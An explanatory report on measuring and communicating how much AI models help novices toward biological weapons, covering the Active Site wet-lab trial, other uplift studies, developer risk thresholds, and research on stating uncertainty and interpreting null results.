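# Communicating AI uplift for biological weapons: what research on pandemic, climate and terrorism warnings shows

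## What is known about AI uplift, and why is it hard to convey?

In the debate over AI and biological weapons, "uplift" means how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have, usually the internet. Researchers measure it by giving two groups the same task, letting only one use an AI model, and comparing the results. The model is nearly always a large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Governments and AI companies follow these results because few people know how to make a dangerous pathogen, and a model that could teach others would increase that number.

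Risk communication is the practice of telling people about a hazard so they can decide what to do, and the study of how well such messages work. Its evidence comes mostly from storms, epidemics, climate change and terrorism. Anyone who briefs a minister or a company board on uplift has to convey two contrasting findings. In the one large laboratory trial so far, untrained people with AI showed no statistically significant advantage in completing the core tasks, but AI models now outscore expert biologists on many written tests.

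### Uplift on a task and the risk of an attack

Writers use the term "uplift" in different ways. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) uses it for an AI system's ability to do complex research faster and with less human expertise. Most trials instead compare people's performance. The difference matters because a model can outscore virologists on an exam while a student who consults it still fails in the lab.

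Researchers are interested in wet-lab trials, in which participants do physical laboratory work rather than answer questions or plan on a computer, because much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and cannot easily write down. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, use "real uplift" only for gains in what a person can actually do in a laboratory. Researchers disagree about how much a lack of such skill protects against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a defence.

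Studies also define "novice" differently. In the largest trial, it meant someone with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and half the participants studied biological sciences or similar fields. In a pilot at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, it meant employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The novices in a computer-based study included programmers and people with backgrounds in English and philosophy. An undergraduate paid by the hour to take part in a study is at best a stand-in for the person a security official has in mind.

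Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not give the risk of an attack, because an attack also needs somebody who wants to commit it, and such people are rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet its deadliest bioweapon attack of modern times, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. People who do want to attack may also lack some of the skill they need. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people, but its members never worked out how to disperse it well.

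In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera treats building a weapon as a chain of steps that must all succeed. With seven steps and an even chance at each, the whole chain succeeds less than 1% of the time, so help with a few steps leaves the overall odds very low. That holds if AI helps with only one step, since making a single step certain raises the odds from about 0.8% to 1.6%. The argument is weaker if AI helps a little with every step, because raising all seven from 50% to 60% brings the odds to 2.8%, more than three times the original figure. The calculation also allows only one try per step, but a patient attacker can repeat a failed step. Results on intermediate steps therefore deserve attention even when hardly anyone completes the whole chain.

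Forecasters appear to discount uplift similarly when they convert it into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents judged that if a future trial showed fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. These are opinions about a hypothetical result, but they show that informed people do not assume risk rises in proportion to uplift.

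### The Active Site trial

The main evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, most of whom work at the research non-profit Active Site. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 novices eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that stop a model from answering dangerous questions.

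The five tasks together model the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Before the trial began, the researchers registered success at all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) as their main outcome. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. Staff taught them only laboratory safety, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The people who scored the results did not know who had used AI.

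Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is a null result, meaning there was no statistically significant difference between the groups. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes both a serious hindrance and a more than twofold improvement.

The picture changes a little lower down. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, gives the success rate for each task:

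| Task | With AI and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

No row shows a statistically significant difference, though cell culture comes close, and the AI group finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the work into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of 22, all but the last step of molecular cloning. (Active Site reports a similar pattern in its own account, but counts 16 of 17 steps.) After the fact, they also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which put the effect of AI on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people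 had finished, and it should carry less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

These numbers were far lower than specialists and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, had predicted. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and their prediction for the AI group was further off. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, offered one reason in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026), saying that the models often gave quick answers that looked plausible and were wrong. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

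The trial also left out much of the work of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, which would make the tasks easier than the real thing. But the trial may also have understated how much AI could help. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at, and the models were those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

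### Pilots, computer studies and planning exercises

Only a handful of other studies have put novices in a wet lab, and all of them were tiny or short. At Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees for a three-day exercise with bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had finished. The researchers report three of five for the comparison group, but their own description of the second round adds up to two. Because each person accounts for 20 percentage points in groups this small, and a specialist helped anyone who got stuck, the pilot provides little evidence about the size of any effect. The researchers call the results consistent with uplift. They also doubt that such studies should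 aim for statistical significance, and would rather record in detail where people get stuck and what the AI does for them there.

The gap between novices with AI and those without it becomes large when the work moves from the lab to a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Ten people from outside the sciences answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, were each given coding tasks to do either with AI or without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it.

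Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which expert scores existed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work, novices with AI scored 28% and experts 22%, according to the Hindustan Times report. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher by themselves than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the AI.

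Both of these 2026 studies used novices and many of the same mid-2025 models, so the most likely reason for their different results is the kind of task. AI helped much more with answering questions about a procedure than with carrying it out. However, the participants and scoring also differed, and no study has yet put the same people through both kinds of test.

Earlier work dealt mainly with planning. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, had people write plans for a biological attack with and without an LLM, and found no significant difference in quality. Refusals by the public models they used hindered the work. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies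 used models that are now several generations old.

Anthropic later ran trials in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have run a trial of this kind. According to Zhang and colleagues, participants with access to the model showed notable gains, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

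### What developers concluded in 2026

AI companies cannot wait for an eight-week trial each time they finish a model, so they judge it from the evidence they have. Anthropic publishes its judgements in system cards, which report how a developer tested a model before release. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological capability. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expertise needed to make a novel one.

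During 2026 Anthropic mostly answered yes on CB-1 for its strongest models. It continued to answer no on CB-2, but grew less confident. In April it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, according to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the model's card. The companion notes, *CB Threat Models*, list the reasons for answering no on CB-2, including that the model could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. In trials Anthropic ran for the card, biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with AI than with the internet alone, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

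By June, Anthropic was calling the decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in the card for its next models, *Claude Fable 5*. According to the same card, Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Anthropic described the uplift from the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 to people who would otherwise lack the ability as limited, with some uncertainty. In July it placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 and short of CB-2. It reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 in its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, again "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, highlights how much that verdict depends on evaluations that people have to run by hand.

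These cards and the Active Site trial do not necessarily contradict each other, even though one developer states that its model could help a person with basic training to make a weapon and the trial, the best available, detected no significant help. The models are about a year apart, and the burden of proof differs. A trial is designed to test whether the evidence is strong enough to show that AI helps, while a cautious developer needs evidence strong enough to rule that out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards in 2025 because, according to the Hindustan Times report, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. When evidence is thin, researchers can be right to report no significant effect and developers can be right not to rule out help.

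New laboratory data would settle some of this, but as of December 2026 no group appears to have published a wet-lab trial that used 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes wet-lab trials at an early stage. The company had completed a small planning exercise, which tested whether its Beam model helped novices more than a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded from this exercise that neither model offers material uplift, though it acknowledged a small sample and a large outlier. Comparing two models can indicate which one helps more, but it is weak evidence that neither helps, and a busy official would be unlikely to notice this distinction.

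### A low level beside a steep trend

In laboratory tests, AI models from mid-2025 appear to provide little uplift, and nobody has published a measurement for the models people use today. But test scores are rising steeply. People who hear only about the low uplift, or only about the rising scores, will be misled.

"A study of 153 people found that AI gave no significant help" is true, but an official who hears only that could take it to mean that AI is safe. The statement omits how old the evidence is. One of the trial's authors notes, in a post for the AI evaluation group METR, that four new frontier models came out while the trial was still running. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes part of the null result to consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

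OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but about one in twenty people who had o3 in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks. An official who hears only about the test scores could easily conclude that an amateur with o3 can do what a virologist can.

The trial's results can also support opposite headlines, both accurate. Participants with AI finished the core sequence slightly less often than those without it, but they were ahead at nearly every step. Participants' impressions diverged as well. Between the second week and the eighth, those without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI grew less convinced that it had.

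More frequent trials would narrow the gap between level and trend but not close it. An author writing for METR would like one every six months, and puts the first at $1.9 million and more than a year's work for a team of four. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. For the foreseeable future, then, a measured level will describe models that users have already replaced, so anyone reporting it needs to give its date as well as its value.

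### When findings about other warnings apply

Epidemiologists have faced a version of this problem when explaining small case counts that were doubling every few days, and so have intelligence analysts when reporting threats that had not yet materialised. Research on how audiences responded to such warnings applies to AI uplift only where the conditions that produced a finding are also present, and four conditions matter most.

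People learn from warnings through repeated feedback. Someone who lives in tornado country hears many alerts and finds out within hours whether each one was right, so researchers can study how trust changes with the accuracy of past alerts. But AI uplift has been tested in only one large wet-lab trial, and it may take decades to find out whether a warning about bioterrorism was right.

People also have to be able to tell whether the event happened. A hurricane's landfall is easy to confirm, but after a biological attack, investigators might never establish whether AI had contributed. Hong and colleagues note that even in the laboratory, researchers have no agreed standard for how much help to a novice counts as meaningful.

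With a known base rate, an audience can see how often an event happens anyway. Hydrologists can estimate one for floods from long records, but there have been too few biological attacks for experts to agree on a rate. More is known about laboratory tasks, because the trial provided a first estimate of how many novices succeed without AI. That had been a major point of disagreement, and the author writing for METR counts this baseline among the trial's main contributions.

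Finally, much of the research on warnings concerns members of the public deciding whether to evacuate, take shelter or accept a vaccine. Warnings about AI uplift go largely to ministers, legislators, security officials and company executives, who choose rules and safeguards for other people and have advisers to question what they hear. Findings about householders in the path of a storm may not apply to them, and the only way to find out is to look at studies of decisions made by officials.

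## How should deep uncertainty be stated?

Someone who tells a minister that AI's effect on bioweapons is "uncertain" could mean several things, and the Active Site trial shows why these meanings should be distinguished. Only nine of its 153 participants finished the core tasks, so a few more successes in either group would have changed the result a lot. This is uncertainty about a number, which statisticians can express as a range.

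A range does not reflect doubts about the quality of the evidence. If the researchers had recruited ten times as many people, the range would have been much narrower, but the models tested would still have been from mid-2025.

Experts can also disagree about the risk model, meaning the assumptions that connect the evidence to the danger. One such model is Olvera's chain of seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, which gives an attacker a 0.8% chance of completing them all. If the chance per step could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the overall chance is between 0.4% and 1.5%. But if the attacker gets two independent tries at each step, each with a 50% chance, the overall chance is 13%. Changing that one assumption matters far more than the uncertainty about the chance per step. Researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model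 that would produce them.

More participants would narrow the range and a new trial would update the evidence, but neither would show how many attempts a real attacker gets.

### Low confidence and low probability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, has spent decades on this problem. Its 2010 guidance gives authors two scales. Confidence describes how well supported a finding is. Authors judge the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement (low, medium or high), then combine them into one of five levels, from very low to very high. Likelihood is the probability that something has happened or will happen, and each term has a fixed meaning:

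| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A finding can rate high on confidence and low on likelihood. For example, climate scientists can have high confidence that an outcome is very unlikely if many good studies agree that it is.

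"Low confidence" is easy to misread as "unlikely" because in ordinary speech, someone who is "not confident" it will rain thinks it will probably stay dry. The IPCC once encouraged this reading by defining low confidence, for its 2007 report, as about a 2 in 10 chance of being correct. It dropped those numbers in its 2010 guidance and now tells readers not to treat confidence as a probability. US intelligence agencies try to prevent the same confusion with a rule that analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

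If the evidence is thin, experts should have low confidence that AI helps novices make pathogens, and also low confidence that it does not. One of those claims must be true, so low confidence in a claim does not mean that it is improbable. An official who hears only "low confidence that AI helps" and relaxes has mistaken a lack of evidence for evidence that the risk is low.

*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* provides the closest experimental evidence, from a test of evidence-quality labels in a public health context. People trusted information less, and used it less in their decisions, when a label described the evidence as low quality. A label of "uncertain" quality had a similar effect, and adding a reason did not help. People who saw a "high quality" label responded much like those who saw no label, so readers may assume that evidence is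 good unless told otherwise. Setting weak evidence aside can be sensible when choosing a treatment, but doing so with evidence of a possible threat amounts to assuming that the threat is small.

### What readers make of "very likely"

Readers misinterpret likelihood words even when a report defines them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 people sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities its authors had in mind. Readers took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Their answers also varied widely, partly according to their views on climate change.

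Some participants could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while others saw the numbers next to the words in each sentence, which worked better. Budescu and colleagues later repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and adding numbers again helped. A glossary at the back of a briefing is therefore a poor substitute for writing "very unlikely (less than 10%)" each time.

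This tendency to read probability words as closer to 50% can make readers overestimate the risk of rare catastrophes. If an expert writes "exceptionally unlikely" to mean one chance in a thousand, a reader who takes it as one in ten has overestimated the risk a hundredfold. Giving a number helps, provided the expert can defend it.

### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Officials and scientists often leave uncertainty out because they expect it to reduce trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such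 as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The third saw the estimate with the sentence "there is some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

Trust in the number averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale when no uncertainty was mentioned, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the hedge. The drop for the range was not statistically significant. Trust in the report's writers fell only in the group that read the hedge, from 4.55 to 4.19.

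The researchers then pooled the four online experiments. They measured effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium:

| Compared with no mention of uncertainty | Estimate with a range | Estimate with a verbal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

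The hedge and the range differed in more than the use of words or digits. Readers of the hedge knew that the number might be wrong but had to imagine by how much, while the range set limits on the error. Layout also mattered. In the third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, trust in the number held up when readers saw a central estimate with its range, but fell by about a third of a standard deviation when they saw the range alone or a plus-or-minus figure. Adding only the word "estimated" did not lower trust, but readers did not notice any uncertainty either.

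The last experiment ran on the live BBC News website, with 1,531 readers of a story about unemployment rising from 3.8% to 3.9%. Some of them saw that the new figure could be between 3.7% and 4.1%. This range included the old figure, so unemployment might not have risen at all. That makes the story a reasonable parallel to a trial that finds no significant difference. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as other readers did.

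Later work mostly agrees. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people and found that giving a range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source. Stating that uncertainty exists, without giving its size, could reduce both. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies, 23 of which reported null results, and found no overall effect on trust in the source. However, most of the studies used fictitious situations with no real communicator, and a minister may be less forgiving when a real adviser is unsure.

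### When the experts disagree

A range from a single source does not show whether other experts accept it. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 participants by the kind of uncertainty that people read about. They use "technical uncertainty" for ranges and probabilities, and "consensus uncertainty" for disagreement among experts or conflicting evidence. They also distinguish admitted gaps in knowledge from the general point that any scientific finding may change.

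They report that technical uncertainty had only positive or null effects on belief, credibility and willingness to follow advice, while disagreement accounted for most of the negative effects and never had positive ones. But their table includes exceptions to this contrast. In one experiment, ranges raised trust in a source but lowered its perceived expertise. In another, disagreement improved how people saw the state of scientific knowledge.

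The table lists negative effects of expert disagreement for 17 publications. In seven, the only significant drop was in how certain readers felt or how certain they thought scientists were. If experts really do disagree, those readers understood the message correctly. Communicators should worry more about the effects in the other ten, which include lower trust in the source, weaker support for vaccines and less intention to follow health advice.

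Gustafson and Rice counted significant results, so their review cannot show how large the effects were. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) estimates effect sizes from 43 articles and suggests a much smaller difference between technical uncertainty, such as ranges, and expert disagreement. Neither had a significant effect on credibility. Both slightly reduced agreement with the message, by 0.12 standard deviations for disagreement and 0.15 for technical uncertainty, though the estimate for technical uncertainty is based on only three results. Admitting that experts disagree probably makes a message slightly less persuasive, but the effect is too small to justify hiding the disagreement from people who have to make decisions.

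Nearly all this evidence comes from students or members of the public, but experiments with national security professionals are a better guide to how officials respond.

### When officials reverse a confident claim

The drawbacks of admitting uncertainty look smaller when new evidence leads officials to reverse confident advice. In late February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, urged people to stop buying masks and wrote that they were not effective in protecting the general public from the coronavirus. Five weeks later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth face coverings in public places where people could not easily keep their distance. Authorities in several other countries also reversed their advice on masks.

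The effect of changing advice on trust is hard to isolate because so much else was happening. In Ireland, *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that inconsistent scientific statements caused immediate frustration in news and social media, though many articles softened this frustration by explaining that scientific knowledge is provisional. German surveys in *An anchor in troubled times* recorded a large rise in trust in science when the pandemic began and a smaller fall between April and November 2020. So changing advice did not cause a general collapse of trust in that first year.

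*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that key information had been missing. These are people's own explanations for their views, and hesitant people may be inclined to blame the scientists and politicians.

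Experiments can isolate the effect of a reversal. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government announcement about a vaccine. Half read a confident announcement that the vaccine was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The others read that it was 50% to 70% effective and would "hopefully" reduce infections, and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then learned that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

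Trust in the government representative was the same in both groups after the announcement. After the bad news it fell in both, but further among those who had heard the confident version, by 0.34 standard deviations. Intention to get vaccinated followed the same pattern. The true figure also lay outside the range, so the speaker who gave a range was wrong too, but lost less trust. However, the two announcements differed in several ways, so the range may have mattered less than the explanation that came with it.

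Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, also concluded that communicating uncertainty protects trust. They tested this with 800 people, using an invented statement that a vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, found more of a trade-off in five survey experiments with over 6,000 Americans. Emphasising the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could erode trust in some contexts, and playing it down could raise support in the short term. But that gain could shrink, or turn into a loss of trust in science, if the projections were later reversed.

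In the same way, a single new trial of AI uplift could prove wrong an adviser who had told a minister that "AI does not help novices in the lab". Research on false alarms covers the opposite mistake, warning of an event that does not happen. In both cases, stating the uncertainty at the start seems safer than explaining it after a reversal.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

A typical briefing might contain this sentence: "There is low confidence that current AI models provide significant uplift to novices, although some uncertainty remains." It has most of the faults described above. "Low confidence" could mean thin evidence or a low probability, "significant" could mean large or statistically detectable, and the closing hedge gives no indication of size. A clearer version would be:

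In a laboratory trial in mid-2025, 5.2% of novices with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Because so few people succeeded, the true success rate with AI could be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to about 2.6 times that rate. A single trial of older models is weak evidence either way about whether today's models help.

The first sentence gives the estimate, the second gives its range, and the third gives the quality of the evidence. "Weak evidence" is harder to mistake for a probability than "low confidence". The statement includes "whether they help or not" because people tend to discount information labelled low-quality, and an official might otherwise discount the possibility of harm along with the trial.

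Officials can still read even this version selectively. A worried one may remember "2.6 times" and a relaxed one "a quarter". Gustafson and Rice describe research in which people interpreted ranges about climate change and gun control to fit their worldview. Stating the observed rates first at least gives both officials the same starting point.

### Is a range false precision?

Some experts would object to putting a range on anything as poorly understood as a biological attack, and they have a point when the range depends on a disputed risk model. Suppose a briefing put the chance of completing Olvera's seven steps at "0.4% to 1.5%". The arithmetic is correct, but readers would naturally assume that the range covered all the reasonable possibilities, when it covers only attackers who never get a second try.

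Widening the range to "0.4% to 13%" is not much better, because readers can't tell that the two ends come from different assumptions about attackers, which officials might be able to investigate. Readers may also take little notice of the extra width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range without giving any context, people found the number about equally uncertain each time.

It is better to give a separate estimate for each risk model, along with the assumption behind it, than to leave numbers out. Readers who see only "unlikely" supply their own numbers, and Budescu's experiments suggest that these will often be wrong. If the estimates are given as "about 1% if an attacker gets one try at each step, and about 13% with two", officials can see why they differ and ask which assumption better fits what is known about real groups.

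Stating deep uncertainty means admitting that experts disagree, which may make them somewhat less credible. How they present the disagreement seems to matter. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, sources tend to be less credible when half the experts assert a claim and half deny it than when all agree that the matter is uncertain. Experts who disagree about a plot's chance of success could therefore issue a joint statement of where they differ and what evidence would settle it.

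Sometimes they will not have even two defensible models. There have been so few attacks that any range for how often someone will attempt one with the help of AI would mostly reflect whom the author had asked. Then the objection succeeds, and a briefing should give no probability for an attack. It can still give the trial's success rates and their range, because nobody disputes the counts behind them.

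## What does a finding of no significant uplift show?

The researchers in the Active Site trial did not detect an effect of AI on what novices could do in the laboratory, and their data count against a large effect. They did not show that AI makes no difference, and they did not measure the danger of AI helping someone make a biological weapon. A minister told only that the trial found "no significant uplift" could take that to mean no detected effect, no large effect, no effect at all or no danger.

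### What "not significant" means

Hong and colleagues compared their result with what chance would produce if AI made no difference. If their trial were repeated many times under that assumption, the p-value is the share of trials in which the AI group would do at least as well, relative to the internet group, as it actually did. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when this share is below 5%. Here it was 76%, because the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group. That means the result would be unsurprising if AI made no difference, not that there is a 76% chance that AI is useless. The result could also be unsurprising if AI helped a little.

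Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a significance test can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, never for it. Statisticians have long warned that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, a phrase that Douglas Altman and Martin Bland used as the title of a short note in 1995.

Scientists still make this mistake, including on questions that matter for policy. In a dispute over whether a virus threatens wild Pacific salmon, one team tested three hypotheses about how fighting off an infection might harm a fish. The team rejected all three because its results were not statistically significant. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticises this as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

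Some null results are good evidence that a treatment does nothing. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* reanalyzed 43 null results from the 2015 volume of a leading medical journal, using a method that can weigh evidence for "no effect" as well as against it. Support for "no effect" was strong on average but varied a lot, and was generally stronger in larger samples. So it helps to ask how big an effect a study could have missed.

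### How big an effect could the trial have missed?

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. With five successes in the internet group, the difference would have been significant only if at least 13 of the 77 people in the AI group had succeeded, which is more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. If ten had succeeded, about double the internet group's rate, the researchers would still have had to report no significant difference.

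They had not planned for so few successes. From pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and calculated that 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting such a difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than that. The table uses a standard approximation to show how the trial's power depends on the true success rates:

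| True success rates (internet only → with AI) | Chance of a significant result in this trial | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% → 40.4% (the researchers' plan) | 91% | 52 |
| 12% → 27% (the forecasts) | 77% | 83 |
| 6.6% → 19.7% (triple the observed internet rate) | 79% | 79 |
| 6.6% → 13.2% (double the observed internet rate) | 39% | 251 |

These figures are for a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI, like the one used in the trial. The researchers' exact test is somewhat stricter, so the true chances are a little lower. They calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A two-sided test, which can also detect a hindrance, would have had only about a 28% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, and would have needed about 320 people per group to raise that chance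 to 80%.

Researchers usually want a trial to have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. This trial was too small to have that chance of detecting a doubling, so it was underpowered for an effect of that size, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. It had a reasonable chance of detecting the effect that forecasters predicted.

### What the interval rules out

A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of "not significant" because it shows which effects fit the data reasonably well. The trial's success ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. (A simpler method gives 0.22 to 2.83, as methods tend to disagree when there are so few successes.) In percentage points, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher.

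It matters whether an adviser uses the difference or the ratio. The forecasts of 12% success without AI and 27% with it imply a gain of 15 points, or a ratio of 2.25. The 15-point gain is far outside the interval for the difference, but 2.25 is inside the interval for the ratio. Both can be true because doubling a low success rate adds only a few points. Suppose the internet group was a little lucky and only 3% of such novices would normally succeed. AI could then have doubled the rate to 6%, a gain of only three points, and the trial would have looked much as it did.

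The result is strong evidence against the forecast for novices with AI. If 27% of them could complete the core tasks, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. The forecast for the internet group was less clearly wrong, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time.

Active Site says its data give "some confidence" that AI did not have a large effect. That is fair if "large" means a gain of 15 points or a tripling of the success rate, both of which fall outside the intervals, but too strong if it means a doubling, which some security officials would surely consider large.

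### Testing whether an effect is too small to matter

A large enough trial can show that an effect is too small to matter, though no trial can prove that it is exactly zero. In an equivalence test, researchers first decide on the smallest effect they would care about, then conclude that any effect is negligible only if the whole confidence interval falls short of that size.

If officials would care about a doubling, the trial can't support the claim that AI made no meaningful difference. It would fail an equivalence test, which conventionally uses the 90% interval, because that interval reaches about 2.2. The 95% interval reaches 2.62.

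Researchers should set the limit for an equivalence test before seeing the data, because otherwise they can choose one that gives the conclusion they want. The interval for the difference in this trial runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, so the trial would pass with a limit of 10 points. But a 10-point gain on a base of 6.6% would mean two and a half times as many successes. Hong and colleagues registered no limit, and experts do not agree on what it should be.

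Setting a limit before the next trial would force officials to say how much uplift would change their decisions. The limit chosen would also affect the trial's cost, since ruling out a small effect takes far more participants than ruling out a large one.

### Where the 1.4-fold estimate comes from

One trial produced both a ratio of 0.79 for the core sequence and an estimate of about 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62) for a "typical" task. The two figures can differ because they measure different things and are based on different amounts of data.

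Only nine people completed the core sequence, but 95 succeeded at cell culture, 53 with AI and 42 without. The researchers built a statistical model that used the results of all five tasks. A person's chance of success in the model depends on their skill, the task and whether they have AI. The effect of AI can vary between tasks, but the researchers assumed that these effects are related, so the model pulls the estimate for each task towards the average. Results from tasks with many successes therefore help to estimate the effect in tasks with few. The model is Bayesian, which means the researchers started with assumptions about plausible values, which they deliberately kept weak, and updated them with the data.

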